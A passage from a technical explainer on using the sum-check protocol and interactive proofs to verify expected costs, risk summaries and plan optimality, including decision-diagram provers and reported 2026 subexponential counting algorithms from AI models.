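Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable matches this table when x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1. This polynomial, called the table's multilinear extension, is 85 − 50x1 − 70x2 + 100x1x2. It is the sum of the table's entries, each multiplied by an expression that is 1 for that entry's setting and 0 for the others, such as x1(1 − x2) for the entry 35.

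This polynomial replaces the factor 8 − 6x2 in G. The total becomes 2,105 out of 10,000, so the expected loss falls from 2,240 to 2,105 euros. It falls because a storm now often comes with a closed bridge, which makes the delivery fail anyway, so a storm and a sick driver are less often the sole cause of a failure.

Each table adds 1 to the polynomial's degree in every fact it includes, so the degree is high in a fact that influences many others. A fact directly influenced by k others needs a table of 2^k rows, which the verifier must read. The method therefore suits networks in which each fact has few direct connections. In the sums that Shu and colleagues use, up to 400 variables interact through small tables. No variable occurs in more than five tables, so the prover sends six coefficients per round. The soundness error is below 2^−50.

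Chavira and Darwiche (2008), in *On Probabilistic Inference by Weighted Model Counting*, translate a Bayesian network into a logical formula instead. They give each satisfying assignment of the formula, called a model, a weight that depends on the entries in the network's tables. The probability of an observation is then the sum of the weights of all models consistent with it, and computing this sum is called weighted model counting. The delivery's total of 224 is a small example, with the failure formula as the formula and the scaled probabilities as the weights.

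Many cost models are simulators rather than networks. A simulator reads random bits, simulates one course of events and outputs its cost. If it reads m bits, all 2^m strings are equally likely, so the expected cost is the sum of the costs over all the strings, divided by 2^m. The random bits replace the yes-or-no facts, the simulator's gates supply the other variables, and the polynomial needs no weights.

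The simulator can produce a storm with a probability of about 10% by reading ten bits as a number from 0 to 1,023 and reporting a storm if the number is below 102. The exact probability is then 9.96%, and with 20 bits the error is less than one in a million. Costs that aren't whole numbers need rounding too. Real simulators often stretch a short seed into a long sequence of pseudorandom numbers. The sum then runs over all seeds, and it matches the intended expectation only if the pseudorandom numbers are close enough to random for that model.

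### When no prover is needed

If the risks are independent and the cost polynomial has degree at most 1 in every variable, the verifier can find the expected cost without help by replacing each variable with its probability and evaluating the polynomial once. This works because each term is a number times a product of different variables. The average of a product of independent variables is the product of their averages, and the average of a yes-or-no variable is the probability of a yes.

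For the delivery, the multilinear polynomial is x2 + x1x3 − x1x2x3. At the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 it gives 0.2 + 0.03 − 0.006 = 0.224, which is correct.

Putting the probabilities into g can give the wrong answer, even though g agrees with this polynomial in every scenario. With all three probabilities at 1/2, each bracket of g is 3/4, so g is 9/16. The correct answer is 5/8, because five of the eight scenarios fail. The error comes from x2, which occurs twice, so multiplying out the brackets produces terms with x2². The average of x2² is 1/2, the same as the average of x2, but putting 1/2 into g replaces x2² with 1/4.

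With the delivery's actual probabilities the error is larger. The brackets are 0.28 and 0.44. Multiplying them, as a planner might mistakenly multiply the two probabilities, gives 0.1232, and so an expected loss of 1,232 euros instead of 2,240. That answer would be right for a delivery with two separate bridges that close independently, one for each bracket.

Replacing x2² with x2 turns g into the multilinear polynomial and removes the error. This is easy with three variables, but with 100 variables the expanded polynomial can have up to 2^100 terms. A general shortcut for evaluating it with every variable set to 1/2 would also let us count the satisfying assignments of any formula, which is a #P-complete problem.

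Juma, Rackoff and colleagues (2007), in *The Black-Box Query Complexity of Polynomial Summation*, show that raising a polynomial's degree in each variable from 1 to 2 can make its total much harder to find for an algorithm that can ask for the polynomial's value at any point but can't see its formula. If the degree is at most 1 in every variable, one value is enough to find the total over all scenarios, in any field where 2 isn't zero. If the degree can be 2, the algorithm may need 2^n values, even if it chooses each point based on earlier answers. A verifier who can read the formula may still find a shortcut in particular cases, as with the delivery.

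The shortcut also fails when the risks are dependent. In the version where storms close the bridge, the multilinear polynomial still gives 0.224 at the overall probabilities, but the true value is 0.2105. The only costs unaffected by dependence are those in which every term contains a single variable, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the risks are independent.

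### Variance, budgets and medians

An expected cost gives little indication of how high the cost could be, but the protocol can also check other summaries, such as the variance, which measures how widely the cost spreads around its average. The variance is the expected square of the cost minus the square of the expected cost. The prover claims two totals, one for the cost and one for its square, and the verifier checks both and then computes the variance from them. For the delivery, the expected square is 0.224 × 10,000² = 22,400,000. Subtracting 2,240² gives a variance of 17,382,400, so the standard deviation, which is its square root, is about 4,169 euros.

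The probability of exceeding a budget is also a sum, with each scenario's cost replaced by 1 if it is over the budget and 0 if it is not. Suppose a different contract charges for each problem separately: 3,000 euros for a storm, 4,000 for a closed bridge and 2,000 for a sick driver. The expected cost is 300 + 800 + 600 = 1,700 euros, which is easy to compute without a prover. But the cost exceeds a budget of 5,000 euros only when the bridge is closed and there is at least one other problem, which has probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7), or 7.4%.

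With hundreds of risks and widely varying amounts, there may be no short formula of this kind. Counting the combinations that exceed a budget is #P-complete in general, even though the expected cost is still a simple addition. The prover can then claim a value for the probability of exceeding the budget. The verifier adds gates that compare the cost with the budget, and the protocol checks the sum.

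A conditional expectation is a ratio of two sums. For the expected loss on the original delivery when the driver is sick, these are the total for failing scenarios with a sick driver (84 out of 1,000) and the total for all scenarios with a sick driver (300 out of 1,000). Their ratio is 0.28, which gives an expected loss of 2,800 euros. The probability that the bridge was closed, given that the delivery failed, is likewise 200/224, or 89%. The verifier checks the two totals separately and divides them as ordinary fractions, not modulo p. If the claimed ratio is false, at least one of the claimed totals must be false, so the soundness error is at most the larger of the two checks' errors.

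In principle, the protocol can check a sum of any quantity that a program can compute for one scenario at a time, because gates can represent the program. It can't check a median directly, because a median depends on how the scenarios rank against one another. But once the prover has found a claimed median m, the verifier can check it with two sums, one for the probability that the cost is at most m and one for the probability that it is at least m. If both probabilities are at least 1/2, m is a median.

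Other percentiles work the same way. Under the contract with separate charges, the 95th percentile is 6,000 euros, because the cost is at most 6,000 with probability 98%, above the required 95%, and at least 6,000 with probability 7.4%, above the required 5%. For the worst case, the prover names one scenario that costs 9,000 euros and claims that the number of scenarios costing more is zero. The verifier computes the named scenario's cost directly and uses the protocol to check the count.

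## Can the claim that no other plan is cheaper be checked too?

Someone choosing a plan wants to know its expected cost, whether it is cheaper than another plan, and ideally whether any other plan is cheaper. Comparing two plans takes only one more run of sum-check, but showing that no other plan is cheaper is much harder.

Suppose the sender can pay 100 euros for a backup driver, so that the delivery fails only when the bridge is closed. The expected loss falls to 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000 euros, and with the fee the plan costs 2,100 euros instead of 2,240. To prove that the backup driver is worth the money, the prover claims a total of 224 out of 1,000 for the original plan and 200 out of 1,000 for the new one. The verifier checks both totals, adds the fee to the new plan's expected loss and compares the two costs. As with the conditional expectation, the soundness error is no larger than that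 of the weaker check.

One run would also be enough, because the difference between two sums is also a sum. The backup driver changes the outcome only when there is a storm, the bridge is open and the driver is sick. This scenario has a probability of 0.024, so the backup driver saves 240 euros on average for a fee of 100 euros. The prover can claim this saving directly, as a total of 24 out of 1,000.

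The verifier can check a short list of plans one by one, but each additional yes-or-no decision doubles the number of plans. Twenty decisions give 1,048,576 plans. A run with 100 risks takes about 8 kilobytes of messages, so checking all of these plans would take over 8 gigabytes. With 60 decisions there are more than 10^18 plans, far too many to check one by one.

Refuting a false claim of optimality is much easier than proving a true one. Anyone who knows a cheaper plan can name it, and the verifier can check its total with sum-check. But a cheaper plan may exist even if nobody names one.

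The claim also depends on which plans are allowed. In the sand-castle example by Littman and colleagues, someone who digs twice and then builds succeeds with probability 0.4375. If the plan can depend on what happens, they can instead dig until there is a moat, but at most three times, and then build. This succeeds with probability 0.46875 and takes only 1.75 digs on average. A plan that may loop forever eventually succeeds with probability 1. So the prover and the verifier must first agree on a set of plans, such as all settings of m yes-or-no decisions.

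### Why the direct method stops

Let y be one setting of the m decisions and C(y) the expected cost of that plan. No plan costs less than X if the number of settings with C(y) below X is zero. The earlier check that no scenario costs more than 9,000 euros was similar, but there gates could compare the cost with the threshold because a program can compute the cost of one scenario. Here C(y) is a sum over 2^n scenarios, and nobody knows a small circuit that computes such sums in general.

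Without gates, the parties would need a polynomial h to apply to the total itself, equal to 1 for every total below X and 0 for every total from X upwards. A nonzero polynomial's degree is at least its number of roots. If totals run from 0 to 1,000 and X is 210, h is zero at 791 values, so its degree is at least 791. The prover could still send messages of that length. But in the earlier example with 100 risks, totals can reach 10^207. Either h or 1 − h is then zero for at least half of the possible totals, so the degree of h is at least 5 × 10^206.

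The method does work when the numbers are small. *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Thaler and Yi, 2011) applies it to a case where someone uploads a long stream of data to a cloud service and wants to know how often the most frequent item occurs. The service names an item, proves its count, and then uses a polynomial like h to prove that no item has a higher count. To keep the degree low, the two parties first handle the most frequent items separately, so that the remaining counts are at most about the square root of the number of possible items. For a terabyte of data, the messages total roughly a megabyte.

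### Does a good plan exist?

The question "is there a plan that costs less than X?" combines a search with a sum. Complexity theorists place such questions in the class NP^PP. A "yes" answer has a short witness, as in NP, but checking the witness may require answering PP questions, such as whether a plan's expected cost is below a threshold.

Littman and colleagues prove that it is NP^PP-complete to decide whether some plan of limited size reaches its goal with a probability above a given threshold, both for fixed sequences and for branching plans without loops. They start from a problem they call E-MAJSAT, which divides a formula's variables into choices and chances. The question is whether some setting of the choices makes the formula true for more than half of the settings of the chances. In the delivery, the backup driver is a choice, while the storm, the bridge and the sick driver are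 chances. In *Maximum Model Counting*, Fremont, Rabe and Seshia (2017) study the largest number of settings of the chances that can make the formula true under any one setting of the choices.

The prover can show that some plan costs less than 2,200 euros by naming the backup driver and proving the total of 2,100 euros with sum-check. The claim that no plan costs less than 2,100 euros belongs to the class co-NP^PP. Naming one plan can't prove it, because it is a claim about all plans.

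### The general route

This statement still has an interactive proof. By Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, every problem that a program can decide with a polynomial amount of memory has one. Here, the program goes through the plans one at a time, adds up the scenarios for each, and compares the total with X. This takes exponential time, but polynomial memory is enough because the program can reuse the same memory throughout.

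The proof first turns the program's run into a quantified Boolean formula, a logical formula in which each variable is preceded by "for all" or "there is". The program gets from state A to state B in 2^t steps if there is a middle state that it reaches from A in 2^(t−1) steps and from which it reaches B in another 2^(t−1). The formula uses "for all" to cover both halves, which avoids writing the shorter claim twice. After t halvings, only single steps remain, which an ordinary formula can describe.

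The next step is to turn the quantified formula into arithmetic. "For all x" means that the formula holds for both x = 0 and x = 1, so it becomes the product of the polynomial at x = 0 and the polynomial at x = 1. "There is an x" becomes the polynomial for "or", applied to the same two polynomials. Since both contain all the other variables, each quantifier can double the degree in each of those variables.

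The delivery polynomial shows this on a small scale. The statement "the delivery fails whether or not the driver is sick" becomes

g(x1, x2, 0) · g(x1, x2, 1) = x2(x1 + x2 − x1x2)².

The degree in x1 has risen from 1 to 2. According to lecture notes from the University of Maryland, the degree can reach 2^n · 3b for a formula with n variables and b brackets of three. For 100 variables and 1,000 brackets, this is about 4 × 10^33, and neither party could handle a message that long.

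In *IP = PSPACE*, Shen (1992) introduced the remedy of lowering the degree again after every quantifier, using the straight-line replacement described earlier. In the delivery example, reducing the degree in x2 turns x2(x1 + x2 − x1x2)² into x2. This makes sense because the delivery fails, regardless of the driver, exactly when the bridge is closed.

The exchange then proceeds like sum-check, with a different test for each kind of step. In every round the prover sends a polynomial q in one variable, and the verifier compares its values at 0 and 1 with the current claim v:

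| Step | Verifier's test |
|---|---|
| for all x | q(0) · q(1) = v |
| there is an x | q(0) + q(1) − q(0) · q(1) = v |
| reduce the degree of x, whose current value is r | (1 − r) · q(0) + r · q(1) = v |

With the reductions in place, a quantifier can only raise the degree in a variable from 1 to 2, so the messages stay short.

Degree reduction adds many rounds. The quantifier for the k-th variable is followed by k reductions, one for each variable that already has a value. For 100 variables, this makes 5,050 reductions and 100 quantifier rounds. *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* presents a working solver that uses degree reduction, but formulas that describe whole runs of a program are much larger. Suppose the program that searches all plans needs 1,000 bits of memory for 20 decisions and 100 risks. It takes at least 2^120 steps, so the formula needs at least 120 halvings, each with three new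 states of 1,000 bits. That makes 360,000 variables and about 65 billion rounds, although most of those rounds could be avoided by skipping variables that have dropped out of the formula.

Even this method doesn't cover every set of plans. Littman and colleagues list the complexity of finding plans that can be any size and may react to everything that has happened so far. If such a plan may take only polynomially many steps, deciding whether a good one exists is PSPACE-complete, so an interactive proof is possible even if the best plan is too long to write down. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Interactive proofs with one prover cover this case only if PSPACE and EXP are equal, which most theorists doubt.

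### A cheaper bound

If an approximate answer is enough, the prover can use a much shorter proof. Suppose each plan y has a non-negative expected reward S(y), and let M be the largest. Raise every reward to the k-th power and add up the results:

T = Σ S(y)^k, where y runs over all 2^m plans.

The best plan alone contributes M^k, so T is at least M^k. None of the 2^m plans contributes more, so T is at most 2^m · M^k. Taking k-th roots gives

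M ≤ T^(1/k) ≤ 2^(m/k) · M.

A checked value of T therefore gives an upper limit on the reward of every plan, and this limit is at most 2^(m/k) times the best reward. With m = 20 decisions and k = 200, the factor is 2^0.1, or about 1.072, so the limit is at most 7.2% too high. To reduce this excess to 1%, k must be about 1,400.

Fremont and colleagues state the same inequality for counts of satisfying assignments. They illustrate the effect of powers with a password-checking program. One of its 2^32 public inputs leaks 16 bits of the secret and has 2^16 possible outputs, while each of the others has two. The leaky input accounts for less than one part in 65,000 of all outputs, but squaring every count raises its share to a fifth. Fremont and colleagues use powers to search for good choices with approximate counting, without an untrusted prover. For this search they prefer random sampling,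 which often finds a good choice with a small k. But a sampled plan gives only a lower bound on the maximum, and showing that a plan is optimal requires an upper bound.

T has the form that sum-check requires. S(y) is a sum over scenarios, and multiplying out its k-th power gives a sum over k independent copies of the scenario variables:

S(y)^k = Σ f(y, x⁽¹⁾) · f(y, x⁽²⁾) · … · f(y, x⁽ᵏ⁾).

Here f(y, x) is the probability-weighted reward of plan y in scenario x. With 20 decisions, 100 risks and k = 200, the sum has 20 + 200 × 100 = 20,020 variables. The degree in each risk stays the same, and the degree in each decision is 200 times as high.

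The copies are unnecessary. Cormode and colleagues check sums of k-th powers by running sum-check on the k-th power of a polynomial. At the end, the verifier evaluates the polynomial itself at one point and raises the result to the k-th power. Here the verifier can't evaluate S without help, but the prover can state the value of S at the random point, and a second run of sum-check over the 100 risks can confirm it. If f has degree 3 in every variable, the first run takes 20 messages of 601 coefficients each, and the second takes 100 messages of four. With a 61-bit prime, that is about 100 kilobytes. If S(y) can reach 10^207, T can have more than 41,000 digits, which adds 17 kilobytes. The verifier draws the prime after the prover announces T, and the total soundness error is below one in 10^12.

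The prover chooses a reference cost L and an even number k, and proves the value of the sum of (L − C(y))^k over all plans y, where C(y) is the cost of plan y. Because k is even, no term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term. If the sum is small, no plan can cost far less than L.

The delivery has two plans, which cost 224 and 210 in units of 10 euros. The prover chooses L = 217, halfway between them, and k = 10. Both costs differ from L by 7, so the sum is 2 × 7^10 = 564,950,498. A plan that cost 209 or less would contribute at least 8^10 = 1,073,741,824, more than the whole sum. Every plan therefore costs at least 210 units, so 2,100 euros is the exact minimum.

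Comparing two plans directly is simpler, but the same method works for a million. Suppose 20 decisions give about a million plans, with expected costs between 2,100 and 4,100 euros. With L = 3,100 and k = 200, the largest difference is 1,000 euros, and the root of the sum is at most 1,072. The verifier learns that no plan costs less than 2,028 euros. If the prover also names a plan and proves that it costs 2,100 euros, further searching could save at most 72 euros.

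The bound becomes loose if some plans are extremely expensive. If the worst plan has an expected cost of 10 million euros, L must be about 5 million to balance the differences, and 7.2% of that is a gap of 360,000 euros. Narrowing the gap to 100 euros would require a k of about 700,000 and several hundred megabytes of messages. Agreeing beforehand on a set of plans without such outliers takes fewer resources.

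Proving an exact minimum this way is practical only when the totals are small. To separate a best reward of M from one of M + 1, k must be about 0.7 · m · M. For m = 20 decisions, k is about 14,000 when totals go up to 1,000, but about 10^208 when they reach 10^207.

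## How much must the prover be able to compute?

Sum-check relieves the verifier of almost all the work, but the prover still has to do it. The prover must compute the round polynomials as well as the total, and most of these polynomials are sums over exponentially many cases. The protocol therefore doesn't help when nobody can compute the total.

### The standard prover

The standard prover stores values in tables and halves the tables after each challenge, instead of adding up the scenarios from scratch in every round as a careless prover would.

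For the delivery, the prover keeps one table for each bracket. The first bracket, x1 + x2 − x1x2, is 0 when both facts are false and 1 in the other three cases. After the challenge 10 for x1, the prover merges each pair of entries that differ only in x1:

new entry = (1 − 10) × (entry for x1 = 0) + 10 × (entry for x1 = 1).

The rule gives −9 × 0 + 10 × 1 = 10 with the bridge open and −9 × 1 + 10 × 1 = 1 with the bridge closed. These are the values of 10 − 9X, the first bracket in round 2 of the worked example, at X = 0 and X = 1. The rule is exact because the bracket has degree 1 in x1, so its values lie on a straight line.

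The round 2 polynomial has degree 2, so the prover needs three of its values to determine it. At X = 0, the first bracket is 10 and the second is 0 or 1, depending on the driver, so the sum over drivers is 10 × (0 + 1) = 10. At X = 1, the sum is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. For X = 2, the prover extends the straight lines by one step. The first bracket becomes −8 and the second becomes 2 or 1, so the sum is −8 × (2 + 1) = −24. The only polynomial of degree at most 2 with these three values is −9X² + X + 10.

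With n variables, the first round covers 2^n rows, and each later round covers half as many as the one before, so all the rounds together take less than twice as long as the first. The whole proof therefore takes only a modest multiple of the time needed to add up the scenarios once. That multiple depends on the number of brackets and the degree.

Thirty risks give 2^30 rows, about a billion, which an ordinary computer can handle routinely. At 16 bytes per entry, a table of that length takes 17 gigabytes, and a table for 40 risks takes about 18 terabytes. A machine that processes 10^18 rows a second needs about one second for 2^60 rows, two weeks for 2^80, and 40,000 years for 2^100.

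Good engineering can make the prover much faster. Many machines can share the rows, since each row needs only its own entries. Half the work is in the first round, when the tables still hold zeros, ones and other small numbers, which are much faster to multiply than long field elements. But even a thousandfold speed-up lets the prover handle only ten more risks.

Gate variables can greatly increase the prover's work if the rounds come in the wrong order. A program with 30 uncertain facts and 1,000 gates has 1,030 variables, and a table over all of them would have 2^1,030 entries. The two parties can avoid this by fixing the gate variables first, from the output back towards the inputs. Every gate not yet fixed then depends only on facts and gates that are also not yet fixed, so each scenario allows exactly one setting of the remaining gates. A round takes one pass through the 2^30 scenarios.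 If the parties fixed the facts first, an "and" gate could have inputs 10 and 1. Its factor would be 10 for the output 1 and −9 for the output 0, so both outputs would contribute, and the number of terms could double with each such gate.

### Why knowing the total is not enough

A prover who can solve #P problems can run the protocol on any sum of this kind. To find a round polynomial of degree 3, the prover needs its values at four points. Each value is a sum, modulo p, of terms that a short program can compute. The prover can compute this sum by counting the pairs (x, k) in which x is a setting of the open variables and k is a non-negative whole number smaller than the term for x. A term of 12 contributes 12 pairs, so the count equals the sum. With 100 variables of degree 3, the prover needs 400 such counts and a little arithmetic. In general the prover needs the power to solve #P problems,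 because the claimed total can itself be the answer to a #P-complete problem.

Knowing the correct total helps a prover very little without this ability. Suppose a prover has correctly guessed that five scenarios fail, but hasn't done the sums. In round 1 the prover must send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, and might choose 3X + 1. The true polynomial is X + 2, and modulo 101 the two agree only at X = 51. After any other challenge, the prover has to defend a false claim, just like a prover who lied about the total.

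The two subtotals, 2 without a storm and 3 with one, would be enough for round 1 because its polynomial is a straight line. But round 2 requires a sum in which the storm variable is 10, and no list of failing scenarios contains that sum.

Estimates don't help either. A prover who samples a million scenarios of the delivery will typically find a failure probability within about 0.0004 of the true 0.224. With 100 risks at even odds, the same precision leaves the count of failing scenarios uncertain by about 5 × 10^26, and in the protocol a count that is off by even one is a false claim. From the second round on, the terms are also scattered over all the remainders modulo p, so a sample of them gives practically no information about the remainder of their sum.

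### A prover built on decision diagrams

Many formulas have enough structure for a program to count their satisfying assignments without going through them all. In *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (2023), Couillard, Czerner, Esparza and Majumdar attribute the lack of practical use of interactive proofs to their provers, which enumerate all possibilities in the theoretical literature. They call an algorithm "efficiently certifying" if it can also act as the honest prover with only polynomial overhead. Their program, blic, implements such an algorithm using binary decision diagrams.

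A binary decision diagram is a flow chart that tests one fact at a time, always in the same order, and contains no part twice. The delivery needs three tests:

1. If the bridge is closed, the delivery fails. Otherwise go to test 2.
2. If there is no storm, the delivery arrives. Otherwise go to test 3.
3. If the driver is sick, the delivery fails. Otherwise it arrives.

We can compute the probability of failure in one pass from the bottom of the diagram to the top. It is 0.3 at test 3, 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 at test 2, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.224 at test 1. If we replace the probabilities with any field elements, the same pass computes the multilinear extension at the point with those coordinates. A prover with a small diagram can therefore evaluate this polynomial anywhere, even if writing it out would take 2^100 terms.

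The protocol behind blic uses this directly. The prover claims a value for the multilinear extension with every variable set to 1/2, which gives the count. If the risks are independent, the parties could instead set each variable to its actual probability.

For the delivery, such an exchange needs only one message, because x2 is the only variable with a degree above 1 in g. The prover sends

q(X) = g(0.1, X, 0.3) = (0.1 + 0.9X)(0.3 + 0.7X).

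The verifier applies the test for degree reduction, 0.8 × q(0) + 0.2 × q(1) = 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.224, and picks a random value for X, say 3. The prover's polynomial has q(3) = 6.72. The verifier evaluates the two brackets at (0.1, 3, 0.3), gets 2.8 and 2.4, and accepts because their product is also 6.72. Modulo a prime, 0.1 stands for 1 divided by 10. For larger formulas, the exchange moves down through the gates, and every polynomial in it has degree at most 2 in each variable.

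A decision diagram represents only polynomials of degree 1 in each variable, so the prover needs another source for the quadratic ones. Couillard and colleagues found that the quadratic polynomials correspond to intermediate steps of work the solver does anyway. To build the diagram of a large formula, the solver combines the diagrams of its parts, and blic keeps extra nodes that record the intermediate steps. Producing the certificate then takes only the time to evaluate these polynomials at the verifier's points, which is proportional to the total number of nodes in all the diagrams the solver builds.

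On standard benchmarks of quantified Boolean formulas, blic was competitive with leading solvers that produce no proof, and it could outperform other solvers that use decision diagrams and do produce one. The prover and verifier exchanged about a tenth as many bytes as existing proof formats need, and the verifier's run time was several orders of magnitude shorter. The error probability was at most 10^-10. For comparison, written proofs that a hard formula has no satisfying assignment can run to petabytes.

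All this requires the diagrams to be small, and their size can depend on the order of the tests. For example, a factory might have 50 machines, each with a main part and a spare, and stop production if both parts of any one machine fail. A diagram that tests the parts machine by machine has 100 nodes. One that tests all the main parts before any spare has 2^51 − 2 nodes, over two million billion, because it needs a separate path for each combination of failed main parts. For some functions, every order gives a diagram of exponential size.

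### Formulas that are nearly trees

Another useful kind of structure appears when we draw the formula as a graph, with a dot for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a bracket. The graph's treewidth measures how far it is from being a tree. For the delivery, the graph is a chain, storm–bridge–driver, with treewidth 1.

On a chain, a program can count satisfying assignments from one end to the other while keeping only two numbers, the count with the latest variable at 0 and the count with it at 1. In the delivery example, these are 1 and 2 after the bridge. If the driver is healthy (x3 = 0), the bridge must be closed, which leaves 2 cases, and if the driver is sick, all 3 cases are allowed, so the total is 5. A chain of 100 variables with 99 such brackets has about 9.27 × 10^20 satisfying assignments, which this method counts in 99 short steps.

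For treewidth w, the program needs tables of up to about 2^(w+1) entries instead of two numbers. It multiplies and adds whatever numbers the brackets contain, so it can compute the round polynomials the same way after challenges replace some of the variables. With 100 variables, degree 3 and treewidth 20, one sum takes roughly 100 × 2^21 steps. The prover needs 400 sums, which take fewer than 10^11 steps in total, and a computer can finish them in minutes.

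If the structure is very simple, the verifier can do the calculation alone. The prover is most useful when a shortcut exists but still takes, say, 2^40 steps, or when finding a good order for the diagram takes a lot of experimentation. The verifier doesn't need to know which shortcut the prover used.

### The counting algorithms of October 2026

For 25 years, complexity theorists mostly relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to estimate how much work a prover must do when a formula has no such structure. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it for 3-CNF formulas, in which "and" joins brackets that each contain up to three variables or their negations, joined by "or". According to this hypothesis, there is a constant δ > 0 such that deciding whether a 3-CNF formula with n variables has a satisfying assignment takes at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. Counting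 the satisfying assignments is at least as hard.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved this. Both models had found algorithms that count satisfying assignments in subexponential time, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the bound that the two algorithms share for brackets of any fixed length:

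2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n)) steps, for some constant C.

If the number of brackets is at most a fixed multiple of n, OpenAI's bound improves to 2^(C · n / √(log n)), with a different C, and the algorithm needs only polynomial memory. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) quotes Anthropic's theorem in full. For n variables and m brackets of length at most k, the exponent is C times the smaller of k²n log log n / √(log n) and km / √(log m).

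Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods using the same formula that describes the delivery. Counting is difficult because x2 appears in both brackets. The method replaces x2 in the second bracket with (1 − T)x2 + T·x3, where T is a number that we can vary. Summing the product of the brackets over all eight settings then gives 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second bracket contains only x3, so the sum splits into two independent counts, 3 × 1 = 3. The slope of the line at that point is −2, so going back to T = 0 adds 2 and gives 5, the count for the original formula.

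For large formulas, the line becomes a curve of higher degree, and the algorithm reconstructs it from several values of T at which the formula nearly splits into separate groups of variables. Computing the slopes takes the most computation, because they still depend on variables from different groups. OpenAI proves its tightest bounds with a second method, which combines small tables along a network.

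Anthropic's algorithm also works with a network of tables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how it rewrites the network as a sum of simpler ones, merges groups of tables and repeats the process. Each level of recursion squares the number of tables but lowers the exponent by a factor of only about √2. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, which gives the √(log n) in the bound. The gain therefore grows slowly. Even with 2^100 variables, √(log₂ n) is only 10.

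Both companies published versions of their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle. Lean confirmed a slightly weaker time bound for OpenAI's result than the one in the paper, but still strong enough to refute the hypothesis, according to the Czech news report *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* (Root.cz). Wu and Wang report that the Lean version of Anthropic's proof covers the statement about exact counting.

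Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis in public, told the news agency AFP that they are helping to organise an independent review of both claims (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). They wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification, and asked OpenAI for all its raw data. The company agreed to publish the data, according to *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* on the technology site Enter.co. At the end of October the review had not reached a verdict, but researchers have begun to build on the result. Brunner and colleagues treat the hypothesis as false, while Dias and Lima accept the proofs without assessing them.

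Whether a prover could use such an algorithm depends on the constant C, which OpenAI's paper doesn't state. If C were 1, the bound for formulas with few brackets would be about 10^14 steps for 100 variables, which would take an ordinary computer a little over a day. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof and got about 600,000 for typical random 3-CNF formulas. That makes the bound for 100 variables about 2^28,000,000 steps, compared with 2^100 for trying every assignment.

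Dias and Lima have estimated how large a formula must be before the proved bounds improve on exhaustive search, and Majdoddin has made the same estimate for the best earlier algorithms.

| Analysis | Algorithm | Formulas | No proved gain below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dias and Lima | OpenAI | brackets at most a fixed multiple of variables | 2^1,000,000,000 variables and brackets |
| Majdoddin | OpenAI | as many brackets as variables | 2^44,000,000,000 brackets |
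| Majdoddin | Anthropic | as many brackets as variables | 2^33,858 brackets, or 2^420 with improvements |
| Majdoddin | Anthropic | any 3-CNF formula | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, or 2^(8.6 × 10^9) with improvements |

Even the smallest of these numbers, 2^420, is about 10^126, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Majdoddin wrote his paper with Anthropic's Claude models, and some of its figures are estimates, but he notes that another researcher, Tulsyan, independently got 2^33,858. He also proves, in a simplified cost model, that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's gives any gain on general 3-CNF formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, so better constants alone won't make the method usable.

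Exact counters such as sharpSAT and d4 remain the practical standard for formulas of realistic size. Dias and Lima explain that these counters store the counts of parts of the formula for reuse. They work better on formulas with more structure, and random formulas have little, since their treewidth typically grows in proportion to n. A counter that outputs only the total would still need an extension like blic's to act as a prover.

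The hypothesis had served as evidence that no prover can avoid exponential work on the hardest formulas. Brunner and colleagues propose to rely instead on an older conjecture, made by Stearns and Hunt in 1990. It is equivalent to saying that no algorithm can solve every 3-CNF formula in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other exponent below 1 in place of 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this conjecture. If it holds, the prover's worst-case work stays very close to exponential. A much faster counting algorithm would reduce an honest prover's work without making it easier to prove false claims, because sum-check is already sound against provers with unlimited computing power.

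### Sums that have no short calculation

Folding tables, evaluating decision diagrams and counting along a tree each consist of a fixed series of additions, subtractions and multiplications. In 1979, Valiant raised the algebraic question of whether such a series of polynomial length always exists.

If the probabilities of n independent risks are treated as variables p1, …, pn, the expected loss is a polynomial in them. For the delivery, it is 10,000 × (p2 + p1p3 − p1p2p3), which takes only a few operations to evaluate. For a longer formula, the polynomial still has a short definition, but that definition is a sum over 2^n scenarios.

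The class VP contains the families of polynomials whose degree and number of operations needed to compute them grow polynomially. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) defines a version of the class VNP as sums of such polynomials over all 0/1 settings of polynomially many variables. These sums have the same form as the ones sum-check verifies, except that some variables are left unsummed. Valiant's conjecture is that VP ≠ VNP, which means that some families of these sums can't be computed with polynomially many operations.

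The permanent is the standard candidate. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) recalls that every polynomial in VNP is a special case of a permanent that is only polynomially larger, except in fields where 1 + 1 = 0. The permanent also turns up inside an expected cost. Suppose p_ij is the probability that boy i is willing to dance with girl j, and a cost of 1 falls due if everyone has exactly one willing partner. For two boys and two girls, the expected cost is

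p11·p22·(1 − p12)(1 − p21) + p12·p21·(1 − p11)(1 − p22).

The lowest-degree terms of this expected cost, p11·p22 + p12·p21, are the permanent of the table of probabilities, and the same holds for any number of pairs. A short calculation of a polynomial can always be turned into a fairly short calculation of its terms of a given degree. So if the permanent has no short calculation, neither does this expected cost.

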